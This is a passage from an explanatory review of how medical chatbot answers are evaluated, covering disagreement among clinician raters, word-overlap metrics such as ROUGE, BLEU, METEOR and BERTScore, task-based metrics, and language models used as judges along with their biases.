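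The most useful finding in practice is that raters disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or left out context. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases with ambiguity or missing context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

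This makes sense if raters fill gaps in the question differently. When someone asks what to take for a sore knee and mentions no other medicines, one doctor may picture a healthy 30-year-old and approve of ibuprofen, while another may picture an older patient on warfarin and reject it. When the evidence is unclear, both doctors may know this and expect the answer to include that caveat.

However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for differences between the criteria. A criterion about asking for missing details may be harder to judge than most. If the finding holds, the nurses who rejected incomplete questions in Rwanda probably made the doctors' ratings more consistent.

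In 94.1% of the cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so nearly every dispute is a tie. A tie doesn't show whether one of the two holds a rare view or the profession is evenly split. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate settled differences of opinion from lapses of attention. Lapses could matter a good deal. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

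### Psychiatrists who disagreed and therapists who agreed

Two 2026 studies of mental health chatbots reached nearly opposite results on clinician agreement. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, which produced the very low ICCs mentioned earlier, the three psychiatrists agreed poorly on everything they rated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, reports good agreement among six clinicians.

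| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters** | 3 psychiatrists, who each rated everything | 2 psychologists and 4 counsellors or therapists from one company, 3 per conversation |
| **Material** | 360 single answers | 90 simulated conversations |
| **Form** | 8 qualities, each scored from 1 to 5 | 30 specific items, leading to one of 4 ratings on each of 5 dimensions |
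| **Preparation** | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| **Krippendorff's alpha, overall** | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts about conditions from ADHD to psychosis and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Psychiatrists rated the answers and agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a boundaries score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

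Interviews showed why the raters disagreed. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More broadly, Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while Rater B cared most about whether an answer would lead someone to seek help. Rater C put more weight on the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that better training would not remove the differences.

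Jafari and colleagues' claim that Rater C saw the most potential for harm conflicts with their published rubric. They base the claim on C's harm scores, which were the highest, but a 5 for severity on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C's average of 4.73 would make C the most lenient of the three. Rater C was either strict throughout or strict about tone and disclaimers but lenient about harm, depending on whether the paper's interpretation or its rubric is correct.

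The psychiatrists also disagreed more about suicide than about most other topics. Their scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the group's average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. That difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed slightly more about answers on hallucinations than about those on suicide.

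Bentley and colleagues were checking VERA-MH, an open-source test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. It assesses how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. A language model plays the user, and an LLM judge scores the conversation. The clinicians filled in the same form as the judge. Most items on the form cover things a reader can look for, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave the details of a crisis service. The most serious fault determines each dimension's rating: "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm". A fourth rating, "not relevant", covers conversations with no sign of risk.

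All three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time. When their ratings were compared in pairs, 229 of 1,350 pairs (17%) differed. The most common disagreement, in 63 of those 229 pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item can cause this, because a clinician who thinks the chatbot failed to ask about suicidal thoughts has to choose the worst rating for that dimension, however good the rest of the conversation was.

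The LLM judge, GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority verdict, while the clinicians reached 0.77 with one another. A majority verdict is easier to match than any single clinician because it leaves out one clinician's lone mistakes, so the higher figure does not mean that the judge did better. When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the panel as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives the same warning about comparing LLM judges with an average of two experts.

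### Explaining the gap

Both teams calculated Krippendorff's alpha, so the choice of statistic cannot explain the gap between 0.15 and 0.77, but it does distort other comparisons. Pairs of raters disagreed at similar rates, on 17% of the VERA-MH ratings and 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 for VERA-MH and about 0.36 for HealthBench. The VERA-MH clinicians used four ratings fairly evenly, so chance alone would have produced disagreement about 72% of the time, compared with 35% for HealthBench. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the same effect with models that gave mostly wrong answers.

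The number of answers does not explain the gap either, since the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (0.13 to 0.17 for the psychiatrists and 0.71 to 0.82 for the Spring Health clinicians). But these intervals only account for chance in which answers were rated, and which clinicians rated them may matter more. On boundaries, Rater A and Rater B had averages within 0.3 points of each other, while Rater C's was at least 1.4 points lower. With a different third psychiatrist, the gap might have been much smaller.

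Differences in the material being rated probably explain part of the gap. The psychiatrists' average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 5, so most answers were fairly good and the raters had less real difference to detect. Spring Health's simulated users ranged from people at no risk to people in immediate danger, and the chatbots' ratings varied widely.

The Spring Health clinicians may also have shared habits and rules for dealing with suicidal clients. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated agreement, and that the results might not hold without such intensive training. In an earlier trial, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated conversations after limited training, using a form that did not distinguish clearly between the possible ratings. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time, compared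 with 17% in the later study. The team changed the form, the training and the conversations between the two studies, so the comparison cannot show which change helped most. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) give much of the credit to the revised form, which breaks each judgement into a series of narrow questions.

*What Users Cannot See* provides a better-controlled comparison, because the same two experts rated the same 60 responses in three ways. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Agreement varied even though employer, training and material stayed the same, which suggests that it depends partly on the question. But the intervals around these values are wide, so chance could explain some of the difference.

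Clinicians given detailed instructions may still disagree when the qualities they rate are broad. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a general tool for rating health content from AI, with ten four-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. Fifteen clinicians tried it on 250 items, including answers to questions from Reddit, generated videos and letters between doctors. Two clinicians chose exactly the same rating between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the task.

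When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four ratings into positive and negative, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. They infer that the clinicians disagreed more often about how good or bad an item was than about whether it was good or bad. That is probably right, although merging categories nearly always raises agreement. The instructions may also have caused some disagreement, because each clinician had to imagine what an expert would have produced before scoring, and two clinicians who imagine different answers can easily give the same text different scores. Eight of the 15 clinicians were only "somewhat confident" about imagining the expert's answer.

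The wording of the form seems the most likely main cause of the gap between the two mental health studies, but nobody has tested its effect separately from those of training and a shared employer. Giving the VERA-MH form to clinicians outside Spring Health, with and without the training, would help show whether the wording is the main cause.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

A specific form can also make clinicians' ratings agree while their opinions still differ. Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot has to remind users that it is an AI. The VERA-MH form classes leaving out this reminder as "suboptimal", so a clinician who considers the omission dangerous cannot record that. The form's designers settled the question before anyone rated a conversation, though Belli and colleagues did invite public comments on the test for 60 days.

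Developers need a single verdict because they have to release a chatbot or hold it back, even if two psychiatrists disagree about it. Many disagreements are also just mistakes. If one doctor notices that an answer omits the warning about ibuprofen and another does not, a short conversation will usually resolve it. Even without discussion, averaging ratings cancels out some random error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, still only fair by the standard Jafari and colleagues use.

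Averaging works badly when raters hold different standards. If Rater A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and Rater C scores it 2, the average is 3. But neither psychiatrist thinks the answer fits the rubric's description of a 3, which is an answer with a partial disclaimer that still tells the user too firmly what to do.

Jafari and colleagues are also sceptical of discussion, arguing that a long one may measure how well a group conforms and would force at least one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position. They doubt that there is always a correct answer. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They would rather have raters declare their clinical approach first, report the scores for each approach separately, and send the most disputed answers for human review. Borgohain and Mariathas also want benchmarks to keep every verdict, so that researchers can distinguish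 a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians.

Recording the range of clinicians' opinions costs more than it may seem. Two raters can only agree or split evenly. Estimating whether 10% or 40% of doctors would call an answer dangerous might take 30 raters, which would cost about $275 per answer at the Rwandan fee of $9.17 each.

When raters disagree, the evaluation team also needs a rule for deciding whether to reject an answer. Rejecting any answer that even one rater calls harmful is cautious, but larger panels will then reject more safe answers. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three would reject 14% of safe answers and a panel of ten would reject 40%.

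Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that teams choose between independent ratings and consensus based on the evaluation's purpose. The type of disagreement seems at least as good a basis for that choice. Doctors can usually settle whether an answer mentions a drug interaction by rereading it together. How much it matters that a chatbot never says it is an AI is partly a question of values, so a team should report the disagreement and say whose standard it adopted. Researchers could then test an automated metric first on the answers doctors agree about, and then on the disputed ones to see which doctors' standards it matches.

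## Metrics that compare an answer with a reference text

With an overlap metric, an expert has to write or approve a reference answer only once for each question, and software can then score any number of chatbot answers against it. But the reference answer reflects one expert's view, so a chatbot that gives different but equally sound advice, as another doctor might, will lose marks.

The best-known overlap metrics are BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. Researchers designed them mainly for translations and summaries, which have to stay close to the content of a source text. Someone answering a patient's question has much more freedom, so two good answers may share little wording.

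### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts the words that the answer and the reference share:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the answer contains words missing from the reference, and recall falls when it omits words the reference contains. F1 combines the two, and all three scores run from 0 to 1.

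Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" and a chatbot answers "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin". All five words of the answer appear in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has six words, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83, and F1 is 0.91. Another chatbot answers "Avoid Advil while on blood thinners". Advil is a brand of ibuprofen and warfarin is a blood thinner, so this advice is safe, but it shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

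Other versions of ROUGE take some account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Lin (2004), who introduced ROUGE, compared two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score whether one counts single words or pairs. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because it shares three words with the reference in the right order, while the second shares only two.

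BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 to test machine translation, relies on precision. It usually multiplies the precisions for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, then takes the fourth root of the product. For "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin", the four precisions are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which combine to 0.71. BLEU then lowers the score to 0.58 because the answer is shorter than the reference.

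*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) criticizes BLEU mainly for not measuring recall directly. This is a serious gap in medicine, where an answer's worst fault may be a missing warning. BLEU's penalty for short answers does not solve the problem, because an answer can omit the warning and make up the length with other text.

METEOR matches words that are identical, then words with the same stem (such as "take" and "taking"), then synonyms. It combines precision and recall in a way that gives recall nine times the weight:

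combined score = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)

It then deducts up to half of this score if the matching words are scattered. The fraction deducted is 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matching words in the same order. The dangerous answer has five matched words in two chunks, "do" and "take ibuprofen with warfarin", so it loses only about 3% and scores 0.82. If the list of synonyms pairs "Advil" with "ibuprofen", the safe answer has one match and scores 0.08.

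| Metric | "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" | "Avoid Advil while on blood thinners" |
|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | 0.91 | 0 |
| **ROUGE-2 F1** | 0.67 | 0 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | 0.91 | 0 |
| **BLEU** | 0.58 | 0 |
| **METEOR** | 0.82 | 0 to 0.08 |

In longer texts, a safe paraphrase would share some common words with the reference, so it would not score 0. But the missing "not" would lower the score even less. Deleting it from a 200-word answer that otherwise matched the reference exactly would reduce the ROUGE-1 F1 from 1 to 0.997.

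### Comparing the meanings of words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to score paraphrases more fairly. They point out that when the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore uses a language model, such as BERT, to turn each word or part of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Each word in the reference is then paired with the most similar word in the answer, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Precision works the other way round, starting from the words in the answer:

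recall = (1 / words in reference) × Σ over reference words *x* of [max over answer words *y* of cos(*x*, *y*)]

precision = (1 / words in answer) × Σ over answer words *y* of [max over reference words *x* of cos(*x*, *y*)]

F1 combines them as in ROUGE-1.

This should raise the score of the safe paraphrase, since "Advil" can now match "ibuprofen". It may do little to lower the score of the dangerous answer, because a mistake in one word still affects only one term in an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the reference's six words have match scores of 0.97 and the sixth, "not", has only 0.80. Recall is then (5 × 0.97 + 0.80) / 6, or 0.94.

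An optional setting gives more weight to rare words, which usually carry more of the content. "Not" is a common word, so the setting would make the problem worse. If "not" appeared in half of the reference texts and "ibuprofen" in one in a hundred, "ibuprofen" would get more than six times the weight of "not".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the metrics gave real paraphrases higher scores than pairs of sentences that use similar words but differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore still made many mistakes, with an AUC of 0.69, but BLEU (0.53) and ROUGE-L (0.54) were barely better than chance.

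Raw BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them as (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for random pairs of unrelated sentences. If *b* were 0.83, scores of 0.84 and 0.88 would become 0.06 and 0.29. Rescaling makes the differences look larger but doesn't change the order of the answers.

### How closely the scores match human ratings

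Even on translation, these metrics are much better at comparing whole systems than at judging single sentences. When Banerjee and Lavie compared seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, METEOR's system scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human judges' scores, compared with 0.82 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.33. Combining hundreds of sentences cancels out many of the errors in single scores, but that doesn't help a hospital find the one answer that could hurt a patient.

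The results for single medical answers are similar. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 25 common questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare diseases. Three specialists rated the accuracy of all 175 answers and agreed well (ICC 0.85). They gave GPT-4's answers the highest average, 4.77 out of 5, so the team used those as the references and tested the metrics on the other 150 answers. The team also tested GPT-4 as an LLM judge by giving it the reference and asking it to rate each answer's accuracy.

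| Automated score | Rank correlation with physicians' ratings |
|---|---|
| **METEOR** | 0.24 |
| **ROUGE-L** | 0.33 |
| **BLEU** | 0.36 |
| **BERTScore** | 0.41 |
| **GPT-4 judge with reference** | 0.76 |

Some overlap metrics also put whole models in the wrong order. METEOR ranked DeepSeek-R1-8B, which the physicians rated lowest, above Mistral-7B, which they rated second among the six remaining models.

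Because GPT-4 wrote the references, the overlap metrics partly measured how much an answer sounded like GPT-4. They might have performed better with references written by experts. The GPT-4 references could also have helped the GPT-4 judge, but its correlation was still at least 0.66 without a reference.

In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) report results that are more favourable to overlap metrics than they suggest. They had six models summarise the records of 30 Moscow patients for radiologists interpreting abdominal CT scans. Groups of three radiologists then agreed on ratings for each summary. The models' average completeness ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.93 out of 5, while their average BERTScores ranged only from 0.72 to 0.77. Borisov and colleagues judged the metrics poorly suited to the task and turned to LLM judges.

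But a narrow range of scores matters less if the metric ranks the models correctly. METEOR ranked the six models in the same order as the radiologists' completeness ratings did, except that second and third place were swapped. BERTScore's ranking was also close to the radiologists'. The metrics were much less useful for judging redundancy. Llama-3.2-3B came first on both METEOR and completeness, but scored only 3.20 for leaving out irrelevant material, barely above the lowest score of 3.17.

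The choice of reference probably explains this. Nobody had written an ideal summary of each record, so the team compared the summaries with the records themselves, which were 2,000 to 4,600 words long. A summary that copies more of the record will overlap with it more, whether or not the radiologist needs the extra detail. Even a good match between averages does not show that a metric can identify an individual summary that omits a tumour.

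At the hospital in Lausanne, Xu and colleagues asked models to suggest diagnoses and treatments for neurology patients, then tried to score the suggestions automatically against doctors' notes. The notes were terse and full of abbreviations, which made metrics that count shared words unreliable. If a doctor writes "CT neg, LP to r/o SAH" and a model recommends "a lumbar puncture to exclude bleeding around the brain after a clear scan", they agree, but the only word they share is "to". Metrics that compare meaning were also unreliable because the models laid out their answers so differently. The team gave up on automated scoring for this task, and three clinicians rated the suggestions for 10 cases instead.

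Xu and colleagues kept ROUGE for summaries of 40 discharge letters because clinicians did not have time to read them. They used a version that measures recall, which tends to favour long summaries, so they added a penalty for length. The penalty moved Meditron3-8B from first place, with a score of 0.287, to third, and put Llama3.1 first with 0.169. Xu and colleagues took the low scores to mean that all the summaries were poor. That may be true, but a good summary could also score badly if its wording differed from the reference text.

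For translations, the team used software to compare the meaning of each English version with that of the French original. Phi4 scored highest on all three versions of this test, but clinicians gave it middling ratings and preferred three other models. Meditron3-Phi4, which cut its translations short and often invented content, came last in both the software scores and the clinicians' ratings. This suggests that such metrics can identify a very poor model even when they cannot distinguish between the better ones.

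### When two automated scores disagree

Comparing two automated scores can settle very little if no clinician has rated the answers. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on exchanges between patients and doctors. On 84 exchanges, the trained model scored higher than the original on BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE. A GPT-4 judge rated 20 answers from each model and scored the original slightly higher on accuracy, comprehensiveness, helpfulness and relevance.

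The evidence for this disagreement is too weak to call it profound, as Sun and colleagues do. The judge's average ratings differed by at most 0.25 points out of 5, and none of the differences was statistically significant. BLEU rose by 549%, but only from 0.003 to 0.022.

The exchanges were also a poor standard. The abstract describes them as authentic, but ChatGPT wrote them. Training on them taught the model to write more like ChatGPT, and the overlap metrics measured that resemblance. No clinician rated the answers, so the study can't show whether the training improved the advice or made it worse.

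### Why researchers still use overlap metrics

Overlap metrics cost almost nothing to run. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore and 5.4 seconds with BLEU. But low cost is a weaker reason to use these metrics now that LLM judges are also cheap. Zhao and colleagues paid about $0.008 per answer judged by GPT-4. At that rate, judging 3,000 answers would cost roughly $25.

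Repeatability is a better argument for overlap metrics. The same two texts always get the same ROUGE score if the software and settings don't change. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge one answer 50 times, it gave the answer 5 out of 5 in 52% of the runs, 3 in 14% and 1 in 34%. That much variation was unusual, but an overlap metric never produces it. Researchers can also compare their scores with those in papers from the past two decades, although the comparison means little unless the test questions and references are the same.

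These metrics can still detect changes in a chatbot's answers. Before a developer replaces the chatbot's model, software can compare the new model's answers with old ones that a clinician has approved. If an answer is identical, the clinician does not need to read it again. A sharp drop in the average score may reveal a fault, such as answers that break off halfway.

However, a high score is not enough to skip the clinician's check. If the pass mark were 0.95, the 200-word answer with the missing "not" would pass easily. Highlighting every difference for someone to read would be safer, but this is practical only if the chatbot's settings suppress random variation. Otherwise, almost every answer will change a little each time.

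### Testing whether a text still does its job

Task-based metrics test whether a text still supports the decision it is meant to inform. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to summaries of 64,734 hospital admission notes. They had language models summarise each note at three lengths, then trained models to use either the full note or a summary to predict whether the patient had heart failure. If a summary has lost the details that point to heart failure, the predictions should get worse.

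| Text | Average words | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Full note** | 412 | 0.94 |
| **Summary written in one step** | 262 | 0.93 |
| **Summary written section by section** | 195 | 0.92 |
| **Condensed version of the sectioned summary** | 87 | 0.90 |

By these word counts, the shortest summaries were just over a fifth as long as the notes, although the abstract calls them "about 20 times smaller". They kept most of the useful information. The loss was larger on a measure that depends on how many of the flagged patients really had heart failure. That measure averaged 0.85 for full notes and 0.78 for the shortest summaries.

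This method needs no reference summary, and it can reveal lost detail that other ratings miss. An LLM judge rated the shortest summaries best for avoiding invented facts, but predictions based on them were the weakest. Both results make sense because a shorter summary has less room for invented facts and useful detail.

However, the test covers only one decision, so a summary could omit a penicillin allergy, or invent one, without changing the prediction of heart failure. A summary might also do well just by repeating an earlier diagnosis from the patient's history. A model trained on thousands of summaries may pick up clues that a busy doctor would overlook. Two clinicians who compared the summaries preferred the one-step version to the shortest one in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for help with clinical decisions.

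The equivalent for a chatbot would be to give its answer to a person or another model and ask what the patient should do. A reader of "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" would conclude that the man with the sore knee can take ibuprofen, so the answer would fail. "Avoid Advil while on blood thinners" would pass if the reader knew that Advil is ibuprofen. But someone has to choose the question in advance, and a question about ibuprofen would not show that an answer left out the limit on paracetamol.

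## Language models as judges: how they score and when they match clinicians

An LLM judge can treat Advil and ibuprofen as the same drug, so it can recognise good advice that shares no words with a reference answer. It can also score qualities that word-overlap metrics cannot, such as safety. How much to trust its scores depends on how developers set it up and how closely those scores match clinicians' scores on the same task.

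### From prompt to score

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary model with a special prompt. The prompt contains the patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the criteria, the scale and a format for the verdict that other software can read. For the man with the sore knee, the scale might be 1 if the advice could cause serious harm, 3 if it is safe but omits a useful precaution, and 5 if it is safe and complete. Many prompts require an explanation before the score, and some include examples that clinicians have already scored.

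Vague wording in a rating scale causes as much trouble for a model as for a human rater. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, advise developers to describe every point on the scale concretely and warn against misleading labels, such as an item called "Implausible" on which 5 means highly plausible.

The developer also decides what other material to put in the prompt. A judge given only the question and answer has to rely on what it learned in training, which may have the same gaps as the chatbot's knowledge. Croxford and colleagues were testing summaries of hospital records, so they gave the judge the original notes. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, supplied a diagnosis written by experts. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and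 Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, supplied excerpts from approved clinical guidance.

| | Croxford and colleagues | Rouillard and colleagues | Collaco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best or only judge** | o3-mini | Jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| **Material** | Summaries of patients' records | Diagnoses of hospital patients | Answers to patients' questions about surgery |
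| **Extra information** | Original notes | Experts' diagnosis and reasoning | Clinical guidance |
| **Verdict** | Scores on 9 items | 4 scores from 1 to 5 | One of 4 labels |
| **Sample for comparison with experts** | 40 summaries | 330 diagnoses | 1,285 exchanges |

An expert's reference answer makes the judge's task easier, but the judge will repeat any mistake in it. Providing guidance takes less work than writing a reference answer for every case because one document can cover thousands of questions, as long as the software finds the right passage.

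### Single scores and comparisons

A judge can score each answer separately or compare two answers and pick the better one. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies, of which 42 scored answers separately and 7 compared them.

One reason to score chatbots separately rather than compare them in pairs is that it takes fewer judgments. Scoring ten chatbots on one question takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45 (10 × 9 / 2), or 90 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Evaluators can also set a pass mark for separate scores, which they can't do with comparisons. Comparisons make more sense when there are few chatbots and quality is hard to define, because the judge doesn't have to decide what earns a particular score.

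### Repeated runs and juries

Some judge models score more consistently across runs than others. Rouillard and colleagues had each of their three judges score each of three diagnoses 30 times. On patient safety, o3's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.10 points, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.1. Consistency also varied widely between diagnoses. Gemini gave one diagnosis the same safety score all 30 times, but its scores for another had a standard deviation of 0.88.

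Averaging several runs of the same model reduces random variation in its judgments, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. An LLM jury is meant to reduce such mistakes by combining different models, usually with a majority vote for labels or an average for scores. If three judges each missed 5% of dangerous answers, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would miss only 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

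In practice, the judges' mistakes are correlated. The three judges in Rouillard and colleagues' study agreed with one another more closely than with the experts. In eight cases, at least one judge gave a high safety score to a diagnosis that the experts considered dangerous, and in five of them a majority did. The jury as a whole had a 4.2% rate of this error, slightly worse than the 3.2% for o3 alone. Combining models still helped with ordinary scores, since the jury's ranking of individual diagnoses was slightly closer to the experts' than any single judge's.

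Some developers have models discuss an answer before they settle on a score. Croxford and colleagues tried this with copies of o3-mini, telling some to score high and others to score low. The discussion cost three times as much as a single o3-mini, and its scores matched the physicians' less closely. In one case, the physicians' median score for a summary's organisation was 3, and o3-mini alone also gave 3 because one event was out of place. In the discussion, both the high scorer and the low scorer gave 5, which became the final score.

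### Testing for bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing the judge the same pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs both ways and picks the same answer in 80 of them. If it picks whichever answer came first in 18 of the other 20, it clearly favors the first position. A common remedy is to count a win only if the answer wins in both orders. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six open-weight models on German clinical texts and found position bias in all of them.

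Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of their quality. It is as hard to separate from the effect of real completeness in an LLM judge as in a human rater. One test adds sentences with no new content to an answer and checks whether the score rises. Researchers can also compare the judge's scores for answers of different lengths that clinicians rated equally.

Self-preference is a tendency to favour the judge's own answers or those of related models. It isn't enough to show that a model gives its own answers high scores, because they may be better. The test needs a second opinion on both sets of answers:

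self-preference = (judge's score − experts' score, for its own answers) − (judge's score − experts' score, for other models' answers)

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 4.5 and other models' answers 4.0. If experts give them 4.3 and 3.8, the judge scores both sets 0.2 higher than the experts do and shows no self-preference. If the experts give both sets 3.8, the judge favours its own answers by half a point.

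Rouillard and colleagues had all three judges score the same diagnoses, so they could compare, for example, Gemini's score for a Google model's diagnosis with the scores from Claude and o3. After adjusting for the case and for how strict each judge was, they found that judges scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.041 points higher on the five-point scale. None of the differences was statistically significant, and even the largest would be too small to matter. But each judge was given the experts' diagnosis, which probably left little room for favouritism, so the result might not hold for judges without a reference.

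Croxford and colleagues also looked for self-preference and found none. GPT-4o matched the physicians about equally well whichever model had written the summary. They add that GPT-4o was harsher on its own summaries than Mixtral 8×22B was, but this is weak evidence against self-preference because Mixtral was generally a lenient judge.

A judge with no self-preference can still miss the chatbot's mistakes. If neither model can identify a drug's interaction with warfarin, the judge will pass an answer that omits it, whoever wrote the answer. Agreement between the models cannot reveal this kind of error, so researchers have to check the judge's scores against clinicians' ratings or a reliable source.

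### How often researchers check their judges

Use of LLM judges in healthcare has grown quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies, of which 7 appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of them. Only 18 studies combined several verdicts, and only 8 used procedures to reduce bias, such as swapping the order of answers.

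The use of language models as judges has grown faster than the checks on them. In Li, Akhtar and colleagues' smaller review, 13 of the 49 studies involved no human evaluators, and the rest used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, including three for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias.

Among studies that did compare judges with experts, the results were often good:

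| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percent agreement** | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| **Correlation** | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians, from Li, Li and colleagues, probably make LLM judges as a whole look better than they are. The medians exclude studies that didn't compare the judge with experts, and researchers whose judge did badly may be less likely to publish. Agreement also depends on the standard used. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

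Judges tend to do better when the task is narrow. A judge that checked individual facts in accounts of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of them, compared with 73% for one that rated counselling. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. This is partly because clinicians also disagree with one another on complex tasks. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, the intraclass correlation between a jury of language models and clinicians was 0.47, while the correlation among the clinicians was 0.43.

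### Scoring summaries of hospital records

Croxford and colleagues used an unusually well-tested rating form, the PDSQI-9. Its nine items cover a summary's citations, accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation, clarity, brevity, synthesis of the patient's condition and freedom from stigmatising language. Physicians at the University of Wisconsin had already used it to rate 200 summaries, each based on three to five of a patient's earlier visits. The team used 160 of these summaries to develop their judges and kept 40 to test them.

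The best judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with five scored examples in its prompt. Its ICC with the physicians was 0.818, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The median difference between its scores and the physicians' was zero, but when they differed, its score tended to be one point higher. On a different task, with 31 summaries of patients' active diagnoses, its ICC was 0.71.

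The 0.818 does not describe how closely one run of the judge matches one doctor. It compares the median of seven runs with the median of up to seven physicians' scores, which removes much of the noise on both sides. Croxford and colleagues also used a version of the ICC that estimates the reliability of an average and ignores any constant difference in strictness. The formula for converting it to the reliability of a single set of scores is:

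single = average / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × average)

Here *k* is the number of sets of scores averaged. With two sets, one from the judge and one from the physicians, 0.818 becomes 0.69. This is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 that Croxford and colleagues report for the same scores.

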